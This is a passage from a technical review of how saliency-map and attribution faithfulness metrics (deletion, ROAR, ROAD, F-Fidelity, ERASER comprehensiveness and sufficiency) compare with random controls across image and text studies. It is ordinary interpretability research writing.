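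On the high-score images, the peaks of the Eigen-CAM and HiResCAM maps missed the polyp only 4.1% and 5.8% of the time, compared with 51% to 62% for the other three CAMs. Deleting the regions these two maps highlighted also lowered the logit the most, so the test ranked the five CAMs sensibly against each other. But random deletion, which covers only about a fifth of the polyp, lowered the logit at least as much, probably because scattered fill pixels break up texture across the whole image, as in the noise experiments of Nieradzik and colleagues.

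Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco note that a mean-colour fill can create unnatural boundaries, alter texture or remove evidence against the class, but they don't settle on one cause. They conclude that a fall in the logit doesn't establish that a map identified anything specific.

Their data also suggest that the network relied partly on dye rather than on the polyps themselves. Of the 721 positive training images, 702 showed polyps that a doctor had already lifted and dyed for removal, and only 19 showed ordinary ones. On separate test images, the network recognised 98% of the dyed polyps but only two of six ordinary ones, and all 18 of its false alarms showed dyed tissue at the edge of a removal site. The deletion test used 1,000 other images, all of ordinary polyps. If the network responds mainly to dye, hiding an undyed polyp may hardly lower the logit.

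This could explain why four of the CAMs had negative results on the full set, where most images had low scores to begin with. It doesn't explain why random removal succeeded, since removing a random fifth of the pixels doesn't target the right evidence either.

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, found a similar pattern with photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. Their small convolutional network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. On 200 of these images, a random pixel order scored better on deletion (0.225) than Grad-CAM (0.356) and Grad-CAM++ (0.340). On insertion, Grad-CAM (0.932) and Grad-CAM++ (0.925) scored slightly better than the random order (0.902).

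They attribute the deletion result to the layout of the images. The leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so a test can remove one compact region and still leave most of the texture that indicates disease. They consider insertion and average drop more informative for such images.

The lead on insertion is small partly because the random order already scored 0.902, which left the CAMs at most 0.098 to gain.

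### When the evidence is spread out

Spread-out evidence alone would produce a tie. If each of the four patches in the earlier example contributes 0.25, every removal order has a deletion score of 0.50. A random order can score better only if removing scattered patches lowers the model's output more than removing a solid block.

That could happen if the network needs an unbroken stretch of leaf to recognise the texture. Suppose it outputs a score of 1 if two neighbouring patches are intact, and 0 otherwise.

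| Removal order | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (one solid block) | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 |
| B, D, A, C (scattered) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 |
| Random order, on average | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 |

The disease is equally visible in all four patches, so a map that ranks them starting from one end is not wrong. It still scores worse than chance, only because neighbouring patches are removed together.

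*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reports almost the same test on photographs of hand signs, where the evidence is in one place. Ahmed and Syfullah also co-authored the leaf study. The networks in the two studies are similar in design and size, with about 298,000 and 291,000 parameters, and both tests used 200 images and the same two CAM methods.

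| Map | Deletion, leaves | Deletion, hands | Insertion, leaves | Insertion, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel order | 0.225 | 0.211 | 0.902 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 to 0.356 | 0.081 to 0.110 | 0.925 to 0.932 | 0.774 to 0.888 |

On hands, Grad-CAM scored best on both deletion (0.081) and insertion (0.888). The random order had nearly the same deletion score in both studies, so the reversal comes from the CAMs' scores. Removing a solid block takes away most of a hand but only part of a diseased leaf. This supports Mandal and colleagues' explanation, although the datasets differ in other ways. For example, the leaves were photographed under controlled light against a plain background, while many of the hands were in cluttered classrooms.

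The fill value may also have contributed. Although both papers describe the test as using a blurred copy of the image, the deletion tests probably used a harsher fill, perhaps a constant colour like the one Petsiuk and colleagues used. A random order should score about the same on deletion and insertion when both use the same fill, but here its two scores are far apart, especially on leaves.

The leaf network would be vulnerable to such a fill. When Mandal and colleagues corrupted whole images, its accuracy stayed above 90% at the four mildest of five blur levels but fell to 20% at the strongest noise level. Scattered pixels of one colour look more like noise than blur. Repeating the leaf test with a blurred fill would show how much of the random order's lead depends on the fill.

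Both papers also prefer Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM++ because Grad-CAM has a smaller average drop, 41.5% against 61.6% on leaves and 53.7% against 97.4% on hands. This is weak evidence for Grad-CAM, because both papers describe its maps as broader, and broader maps are favoured by average drop. Grad-CAM's better deletion and insertion scores on hands are stronger evidence.

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a network that detects AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. The network uses statistical traces that may run through the whole frame, so the evidence can be even more diffuse than on a leaf. They compared 15 real methods and two uninformative maps with a random map, using AOPC as the metric and blurring patches to remove them.

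On 200 photographs with a local AI edit, 12 of the real methods beat the random map with a 95% interval that excluded zero. On 60 fully generated images, eight did. None of the three gradient-based CAMs did so on either set.

| Method | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, fully generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 |
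| LayerCAM | +0.025 | +0.015 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 |

(Attention rollout is a method for transformers. It combines the attention weights of all layers, which control how information moves between patches, into one map.)

The advantages of occlusion and attention rollout shrink on the fully generated images, where there is no edited region to find. That fits the idea that a random order is harder to beat when the evidence is spread out. But both methods still beat it, so spread-out evidence can't fully explain the CAMs' poor scores. Occlusion may have scored somewhat better because it was computed with the same kind of blur as the test used, but attention rollout had no such advantage.

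The comparison also depended on the network. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one on that version. Kuturin and colleagues attribute this to its almost constant output. If a network detects hardly any evidence for a class, no map can do much better than random at removing that evidence. The low-scoring polyp images may have had the same problem.

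### Near-identical heatmaps on silicon wafers

A different cause seems to be at work in the inspection of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut computer chips. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used 64-by-64-pixel wafer maps that mark which chips passed or failed a test. The networks had to name the pattern of failures, such as a ring or a scratch. The control was a random order of single pixels, and removed pixels were set to zero, the same value as the background around the wafer.

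| Network and method | Deletion, heatmap | Deletion, random | Insertion, heatmap | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.689 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM is close to chance on three networks, while attention rollout is far better than chance on the fourth.

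The fault is probably in the maps, because other methods did well on the same test. The random-mask method from Petsiuk and colleagues had deletion scores of 0.091 to 0.130 on all four networks, so each network used evidence that a map could show. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, it scored 0.492, about the same as random deletion on that network.

The heatmaps also look wrong. On the ResNet18 network, Grad-CAM put almost the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the pattern of failures. On DenseNet121, the blob was usually in one of the lower corners. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM's heatmap and the positions of the failed chips was 0.037 for ResNet18 and 0.015 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.318 for attention rollout.

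Jia and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that attention rollout uses the weights that direct information inside the network, whereas Grad-CAM infers importance from gradients. The other is that the Grad-CAM maps are coarse. On Swin-Tiny, the last layer has only 2 by 2 cells, so Grad-CAM can do little more than rank the four quarters of the wafer. ViT-Tiny divides the same image into 16 by 16 patches.

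Grad-CAM also scored at chance on ViT-Tiny, which has finer patches, so coarseness can't be the only problem. A map made from the attention weights of ViT-Tiny's last layer alone scored 0.367, roughly halfway between full attention rollout and Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues conclude that using the attention weights and combining them across layers both help.

The ResNet18 heatmap hardly changes from wafer to wafer, so it is almost an unintended control, similar to using a heatmap from another wafer. It scored 0.486, against 0.498 for random pixels. On this dataset, then, deleting a smooth blob in an uninformative place did about as much damage as deleting scattered pixels, unlike in the leaf result. Zeros may be a mild fill here because wafer maps naturally contain isolated odd pixels. The comparison is imperfect because the upper left corner of the image is background that is already zero,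 so deleting it changes nothing.

The ranking changed when Jia and colleagues filled the removed pixels with blur. The ResNet18 map then had the best deletion score, 0.559, while attention rollout went from 0.221 to 0.693. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips can leave enough of it for the network to recognise. But they report no result for a random deletion order with the blurred fill, so it isn't clear whether any of these maps beat chance. The scores also come from different networks, and ResNet18 may lose confidence faster than the others when a wafer is blurred.

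Defect-free wafers also complicate the average. DenseNet121 had a deletion score of 0.873 on them, perhaps because a wafer with no pattern of failures still has none after some of its chips are deleted. Grad-CAM also produced all-zero maps for many of these wafers, so the software's rule for ties determined the deletion order. Without this class, DenseNet121's average over three training runs falls from 0.525 to 0.482. The lower figure can't be compared with the random score of 0.508, which still includes the defect-free wafers.

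### Pixels, patches and fills in the controls

"Random" meant somewhat different things in these studies.

| Study | Random removal | Fill | CAMs compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, polyps | 20% of the image, probably as single pixels | Mean colour | Worse |
| Mandal and colleagues, leaves | Single pixels | Described as blur | Worse on deletion, slightly better on insertion |
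| Ahmed and Syfullah, hands | Single pixels | Described as blur | Much better |
| Jia and colleagues, wafers | Single pixels | Zero | About equal |
| Kuturin and colleagues, AI-generated photographs | Patches | Blur | No clear advantage |
| Poolpol and colleagues, breast scans | Patches | Black, among others | About equal with black, better with attention masking |

All six controls scatter the removed area over the image, while a CAM removes it in a few solid pieces. A CAM therefore differs from its control in both position and shape, and the score alone doesn't show which of these accounts for a difference in score.

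For the breast scans, Poolpol and colleagues also made a class-independent version of each method by averaging its maps for the three possible diagnoses. With attention masking, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, and its confidence interval then overlapped with that of the random ranking.

Both versions of Grad-CAM are smooth maps from the same layer, so most of this difference probably comes from what they highlight. Their shapes match only roughly, because averaging also tends to spread a map out.

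### Moving or borrowing a heatmap

A fairer control for a CAM would keep the shape of the heatmap and change only its position. This could be done by shifting the real heatmap a random distance, wrapping it around the image edges, or by using the same method's heatmap for a different image. Each deletion step would then remove pieces of about the same size and smoothness as the real heatmap does, and create about the same length of false edge. If the real heatmap still scores better, its position must be the reason.

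The four-patch example shows how much this can matter. In the version where the score falls to 0 once the blanked area splits, many scattered orders beat the true one. Only eight of the 24 orders keep the blanked area in one piece throughout:

| Removal order | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (true order) | 0.375 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.40 |
| B, C, A, D | 0.45 |
| C, B, A, D | 0.475 |
| B, C, D, A | 0.525 |
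| C, B, D, A | 0.55 |
| C, D, B, A | 0.60 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.625 |

These eight average 0.50, compared with 0.406 for all 24, and none beats the true order. The correct map is therefore the best when the control has the same shape.

Research on brain recordings has a similar problem with shuffled controls. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking of Natural Stimuli* (2026) compares several kinds of random control for testing whether brain activity follows a sound such as speech. Shuffling the samples of the speech signal destroys its slow, smooth changes, so the shuffled version correlates with almost nothing and the control is too easy to beat. On the deletion test, scattered pixels can make the control too hard to beat, but the fault is the same, since shuffling changes more than the property under test.

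The same paper shows a drawback of shifting. Some shifted copies of a signal still correlated strongly with the original because parts of a smooth signal resemble each other. Similarly, a heatmap shifted by only a few pixels would still cover most of the same object, so the control needs a minimum shift distance. Real speech segments from the wrong moment, the equivalent of a borrowed heatmap, avoided this problem.

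Borrowing a heatmap from another image also accounts for the tendency of subjects to be centred. A shifted heatmap often ends up near the border, so a CAM could outscore it just by covering the middle of the picture. A borrowed heatmap is about as likely to be central as the real one. Researchers who study where people look have long used this idea. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) describes shuffled AUC, a metric that tests whether a map distinguishes the points where people looked in one frame from those in other frames. A map that only favours the centre scores 0.5, which is chance level.

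A heatmap borrowed from another image can be too good a control if the images are very alike. When every photograph shows one leaf in the same position, a map from another photograph may be nearly right. A tie with the real map would then mean only that the method found nothing specific to that image. On the wafers, such a tie would have immediately revealed the fixed ResNet18 blob.

None of the six studies in the table scored a shifted or borrowed heatmap on deletion. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco made random heatmaps and a centred blob for the polyp images, but used them only to test whether maps overlap with the polyp. On the high-score images, the blob's peak missed the polyp 47.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for Grad-CAM's peak and 82.6% for the random heatmaps.

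Kuturin and colleagues ran the removal test on a centred blob, a smooth map made without the network, and compared it with randomly scattered patches. On edited photographs, the blob's advantage over the patches was 0.037, with an interval from −0.055 to 0.098. On fully generated images, the blob did worse than the patches, with a difference of −0.058 and an interval from −0.120 to −0.002.

Grad-CAM scored −0.042 on the same images. This seems worse than having no information when compared with random patches, but it is about level with the blob, which suggests that the shape of its heatmap accounts for much of the deficit. The score is still no evidence that Grad-CAM found anything useful in these images.

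The same comparison would help interpret the leaf results. If copies of the Grad-CAM heatmaps in random positions had an average deletion score of 0.45, the real score of about 0.35 would be evidence that the heatmaps' original positions mattered, even though random pixels scored 0.225. If the copies also scored 0.35, position would have made no difference to the score.

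## Uninformative maps when the model is retrained

One way to deal with distribution shift is to train a new network on the altered images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a test they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Random noise still outscored several well-known saliency methods on this test.

### How ROAR works

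1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, highest-ranked first, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

Hooker and colleagues did this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed and averaged five training runs each time.

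The new network is trained on images that contain the fill colour, so it can learn to ignore it, and the test images now resemble its training images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed, its accuracy was 0.5% without retraining and 63.53% with retraining. The remaining 10% is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71-by-71 thumbnail, which is often enough to recognise an object.

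The drawback is that ROAR tests a retrained network, while the map explains the original one. For example, if the original network recognises cows by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass, and ROAR removes it from every picture. The retrained network then learns to recognise the cows themselves, its accuracy stays high, and the faithful map gets a poor score.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the image.

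Sarpong and Commey still count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, although its cost has kept it to small experiments. (Hooker and colleagues' own study was an exception, with 540 altered datasets and five networks trained on each.)

### A toy problem with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four contain a signal:

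x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise

Here z is the signal, and a is zero except in the first four features. The disturbance η affects all 16 features, with strengths given by d, and ε is a little extra noise. They trained a linear model to predict the label and removed features in the true order of importance, at random, and in reverse order of importance.

Without retraining, removing features in the reversed order lowered accuracy quickly, even though the first 12 features removed contain no signal. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that ROAR correctly identifies the reversed order as a bad one.

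But the original model does use those 12 features. They measure the disturbance, so a least-squares fit gives them weights that help subtract it from the four useful features. Removing them without retraining spoils the subtraction, whereas a retrained model can cancel most of the disturbance with the four useful features alone. The reversed order is the worst possible if importance means information about the label, but it is less clearly wrong if importance means what the fitted model relies on, which is what a fidelity metric should measure.

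### Noise against 15 real methods

For the main experiment, Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They tested Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each with several variants. The variants included SmoothGrad; SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps from the noisy copies before averaging them; and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those maps. The controls were random removal and a Sobel edge filter.

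The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, after 90% of the pixels were removed. The variants shown are those of Integrated Gradients.

| Map | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
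| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 69.77 | 64.54 | 82.90 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 29.41 | 14.93 | 27.81 |
| VarGrad | 25.25 | 16.43 | 25.15 |

All three basic methods did worse than both controls, and averaging with SmoothGrad made Integrated Gradients even worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far better than random.

The paper states that the basic methods did worse than random removal at every fraction of pixels removed, but its full results contain exceptions. With 10% of the pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, for example, accuracy after retraining was 58.47% with Guided Backpropagation and 60.11% with random removal, where lower is better.

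Noise does well on the deletion test partly because scattered black pixels create false edges. False edges can't explain its success in ROAR, because the new network has trained on such images. Scattered removal should be easy to beat because it removes little information, so it is more surprising that noise outperforms other maps.

### Pixels with negative values

One possible reason is that ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so the last ones left have the most negative values and can be strong evidence against the class.

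A handwritten 7 can have a stroke that looks like a 1. The test leaves this stroke in pictures of 7s, where it counts against the class, but removes it from pictures of 1s, where it is strong evidence for the class. A new network can then learn that a visible stroke of this kind means 7. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this effect under simplifying assumptions and proposes keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them.

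A CIFAR-10 experiment compared networks retrained on the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels, which ROAR keeps, with networks retrained on the highest-ranked tenth.

| Map | Accuracy with the lowest tenth (lower is better) | Accuracy with the highest tenth (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.34 | 63.34 |
| Gradients | 74.05 | 72.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.16 | 83.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.54 | 83.86 |

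Integrated Gradients does worse than noise in the removal test but beats it by 20 points in the keep test. The pixels at either end of its ranking are much more useful to a new network than a random tenth of the picture, as one would expect if both positive and negative values mark evidence.

Hooker and colleagues' results also support this explanation. When they squared the values of the three basic maps, so that the sign no longer mattered, all three became slightly better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have no negative values either, but the sign can't explain most of their lead, because squaring alone helped much less.

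### Reading the class from the mask

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, the paper that introduced ROAD, gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. A network retrained on these images can then predict the class from the position of the blank area. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map gets a bad score.

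The paper expresses this in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. With x′ for the altered image, C for the class and M for the mask (the record of which pixels were removed),

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the surviving pixels reveal about the class to someone who already knows the mask. The test should measure this term. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The last is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the mask is plainly visible in the image, the last term is zero, and everything the mask reveals about the class counts towards the result.

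To test how much the masks reveal, the researchers trained a network on the masks alone for eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy was almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. The masks depend on the original network, so if the maps explain its predicted class, the masks may simply encode that prediction. A second small network could identify the pixels filled with the mean colour almost perfectly, so the masks were easy to detect.

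Unlike a random mask, a real method's mask can reveal the class. This leak gives noise an advantage in ROAR but raises real methods' scores in the keep test. A map that hides pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for another would get a perfect score in the keep test without identifying anything important. Some of Integrated Gradients' 20-point lead over noise in that test may therefore come from class information in its masks.

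*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that a version of ROAR for text also leaks the correct label.

### ROAD and noisy linear imputation

ROAD uses noisy linear imputation to make the mask hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If a neighbour is also missing, ROAD treats its value as another unknown and solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot the exact averages.

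This made filled pixels harder to spot in a test that removed pixels at random. But saliency maps often select solid regions for removal. The method fills these regions with a smooth blur, which is probably easier to spot.

The new fill also makes the MoRF and LeRF rankings agree more when the model is retrained, raising their correlation from −0.01 to 0.61. For SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, the new fill lowered retrained accuracy after removing half the pixels from 74.95% to 67.52%. That is still high, either because the remaining pixels contain plenty of evidence or because the new network can partly detect which pixels were removed.

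Retraining also made little difference once the fill was less conspicuous. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 under MoRF and 0.94 under LeRF, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when the fill was the mean colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The test also once again uses the network that the map is supposed to explain.

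The results on Food-101 are weaker. There, the new fill improved agreement between MoRF and LeRF with retraining but slightly reduced it without retraining, which is how ROAD is meant to run. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also reports that neither ROAR nor ROAD gave accurate assessments in experiments where the important features were known, although it uses this comparison to support its own metric.

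### The data processing inequality

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise a different objection, based on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. For example, a photocopy of a letter can't reveal more about the writer than the letter does. Likewise, a blurred saliency map can't contain more information about the network than the original map, if the blurring uses only the map.

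For a fixed image X, a map A and a processed map Ã,

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where Z stands for the network and the saliency method that produced the map. If processing improves the ROAR score, the improvement can't come from extra information about the network.

Song and colleagues use an example to prove that such improvements are possible. Each image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label always equals the first pixel. Depending on Z, the map ranks the first pixel higher half the time and the second pixel higher the other half. A processing step then replaces either map with one that always ranks the first pixel higher.

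Suppose the two maps come from two different networks, and ROAR removes the top-ranked pixel.

| Map | Accuracy after retraining, first network | Accuracy after retraining, second network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Processed | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The processed map is the same for both networks, so it contains no information about either. It still has the better average score because using it always removes the pixel that determines the label. If the second network relies on the second pixel, its original map was faithful, but ROAR gave that map the worst possible score.

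The example proves only that this can happen, because the processing step happens to favour the right pixel. Experiments are needed to determine whether it happens with ordinary maps.

### Random blocks and smoothed maps

Song and colleagues compared two uninformative controls on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One removed pixels at random and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area.

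| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither control uses the network, so the difference comes from the shape and position of the removed area. A rectangle hides whole parts of a bird, and one that covers 90% of the picture always includes the centre.

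This casts doubt on the good results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. The random control also removed scattered pixels, so some of the two methods' large lead may come from removing solid regions. A random rectangle, or a heatmap from another image, would be a fairer control.

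Next, Song and colleagues smoothed the saliency maps themselves, with either a Gaussian blur or a filter that replaces each value with the highest in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. They used nine maps, including controls, on three datasets with 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels removed, for 81 comparisons. In ROAR, the blur improved the score in 76 of them and the maximum filter in 74. In ROAD, the numbers were 78 and 76, so a less visible mask doesn't remove the effect. Some of the improvements were small, and results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already smooth.

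Zhang, Li and colleagues had seen the same thing on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Their detailed maps scored slightly worse in ROAR than maps from Grad-CAM and another smooth method. When they smoothed their maps, the gap disappeared.

A better score after smoothing isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The average of ten noisy thermometer readings contains no more information than the ten readings, but it is usually closer to the true temperature than any one reading. Likewise, if a map has random errors from pixel to pixel, averaging neighbouring values could produce a more accurate ranking, even though the data processing inequality means that smoothing can't add information. The comparison of random pixels and rectangles is therefore the stronger evidence of a bias, because neither control contains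 any information that could make its ranking more accurate.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting each method's total variation, which measures how much neighbouring values in a map differ, alongside its ROAR or ROAD score, and not ranking methods by these scores alone. On their three datasets, total variation by itself accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods. Methods that produce smooth maps might also be better, so this correlation doesn't show how much of their advantage is undeserved. The experiments cover only images, and the bias may take a different form in text.

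### When a damaged map beats the original

If noise scores higher than Integrated Gradients, either the metric or the maps could be flawed. The metric is the more likely problem if a damaged copy of a map scores higher than the original, because the original should rank higher.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tested this by mixing noise into saliency maps at six levels, from 0% to 100%. They then checked whether each metric ranked the cleaner maps higher when they removed the highlighted pixels. In the table, −1 means the metric put the six versions in the correct order, and 1 means it exactly reversed them.

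| Maps | Removal without retraining | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps in almost the reverse of the correct order, so adding noise to a map generally improved its score. On Tiny-ImageNet, the removal test ranked them nearly correctly without retraining but not with it.

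Adding noise would also help a map that ranked pixels worse than chance. But that explanation is less likely because ROAR put the versions in the correct order on both datasets when Zheng and colleagues kept the highlighted pixels instead of removing them. They blame the leak through the mask and possible problems in training the new networks. Noise would make a mask less revealing, which could explain why it helped. A preference for smooth maps can't explain it, since noise makes a Grad-CAM map rougher.

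The F-Fidelity metric fine-tunes the network once on images with randomly chosen parts missing, then uses that network to evaluate every saliency method. Because the training masks are random, the network can't learn to infer the class from them. During the test, the metric removes only a random portion of the highlighted region, and never more of the image than was missing during fine-tuning.

F-Fidelity was the best of the three metrics in all four rows. But adding noise makes a map rougher as well as less accurate, so a metric that gave smoother maps higher scores would also rank the cleaner versions higher. Shifting the original heatmap by increasing distances would make it less accurate without making it rougher, which would test whether F-Fidelity responds to what the map highlights.

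## Random token rankings on tests for text models

Researchers test text models in much the same way, with a number for each token instead of each pixel. The usual metrics are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined for a benchmark of seven text datasets. Write m(x) for the model's confidence in its predicted class on the text x, and r for the tokens that the attribution ranks highest. Then

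comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without the chosen tokens, and low sufficiency, because it loses little when it sees only them. (Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.)

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a confidence of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the confidence is 0.72. Suppose it is 0.70 for what remains without them, and compare a poor choice of words:

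| Chosen words | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous, seductive | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| a, movie | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The better choice still has low comprehensiveness, because "witty" alone is enough to make the review positive.

DeYoung and colleagues averaged both metrics over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and included random scores as a control. On sufficiency, the random scores matched or beat the model's attention weights on four of the seven datasets. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency was 0.487 for the random scores and 0.583 for the attention weights (lower is better).

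This result is probably due more to the attention weights than to the metrics. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on copies of the text with words missing, beat the random scores on both metrics on all seven datasets. But LIME has an advantage because it learns from the same kind of damaged text that the test uses.

### Diagnosticity

Averages over a dataset don't show how often a metric ranks two attributions of the same text correctly. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, called this property diagnosticity. For a metric F and two attributions u and v,

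D(F) = P( F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v )

They estimated it as the share of N test pairs that the metric ranks correctly:

D(F) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ 1( F ranks uᵢ above vᵢ )

In each pair, u came from a real method and v gave every token a random number between 0 and 1. The real methods were LIME, word omission (the loss of confidence when one token is removed), two versions of gradients and two versions of Integrated Gradients. Chan and colleagues used sentences from film reviews (SST), whole film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG News). They tested BERT, a transformer, and a small convolutional network, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset.

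| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Loss of confidence without the top tokens | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | Loss of confidence with only the top tokens | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | Whether confidence rises in step with importance as tokens are added | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation | Whether removing more important tokens lowers confidence more | 66.9% | 71.0% |
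| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | Share of tokens to remove before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Decision flip, top token | Whether removing the top token changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Choosing at random in each pair would score 50%. Comprehensiveness did best, but in almost a quarter of the pairs it did not give the real attribution the better score.

The metric with the 8.1% at the bottom can only output 0 or 1, and a tie counts as a failure, so a result this low doesn't mean that it tends to score random attributions higher than real ones. If removing the top token changed the prediction for 10% of texts with a real method and 3% with random scores, independently of each other, the metric would score the real attribution higher in 9.7% of pairs and the random one higher in 2.7%. The remaining 87.6% would be ties, so the metric would be uninformative about most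 texts but more often right than wrong about the rest.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports much lower values for normalised versions of the two leading metrics, 39.4% for comprehensiveness and 34.9% for sufficiency. Ties may also partly explain these lower values, if the normalisation gives many attributions the same score.

### Are the real attributions more faithful?

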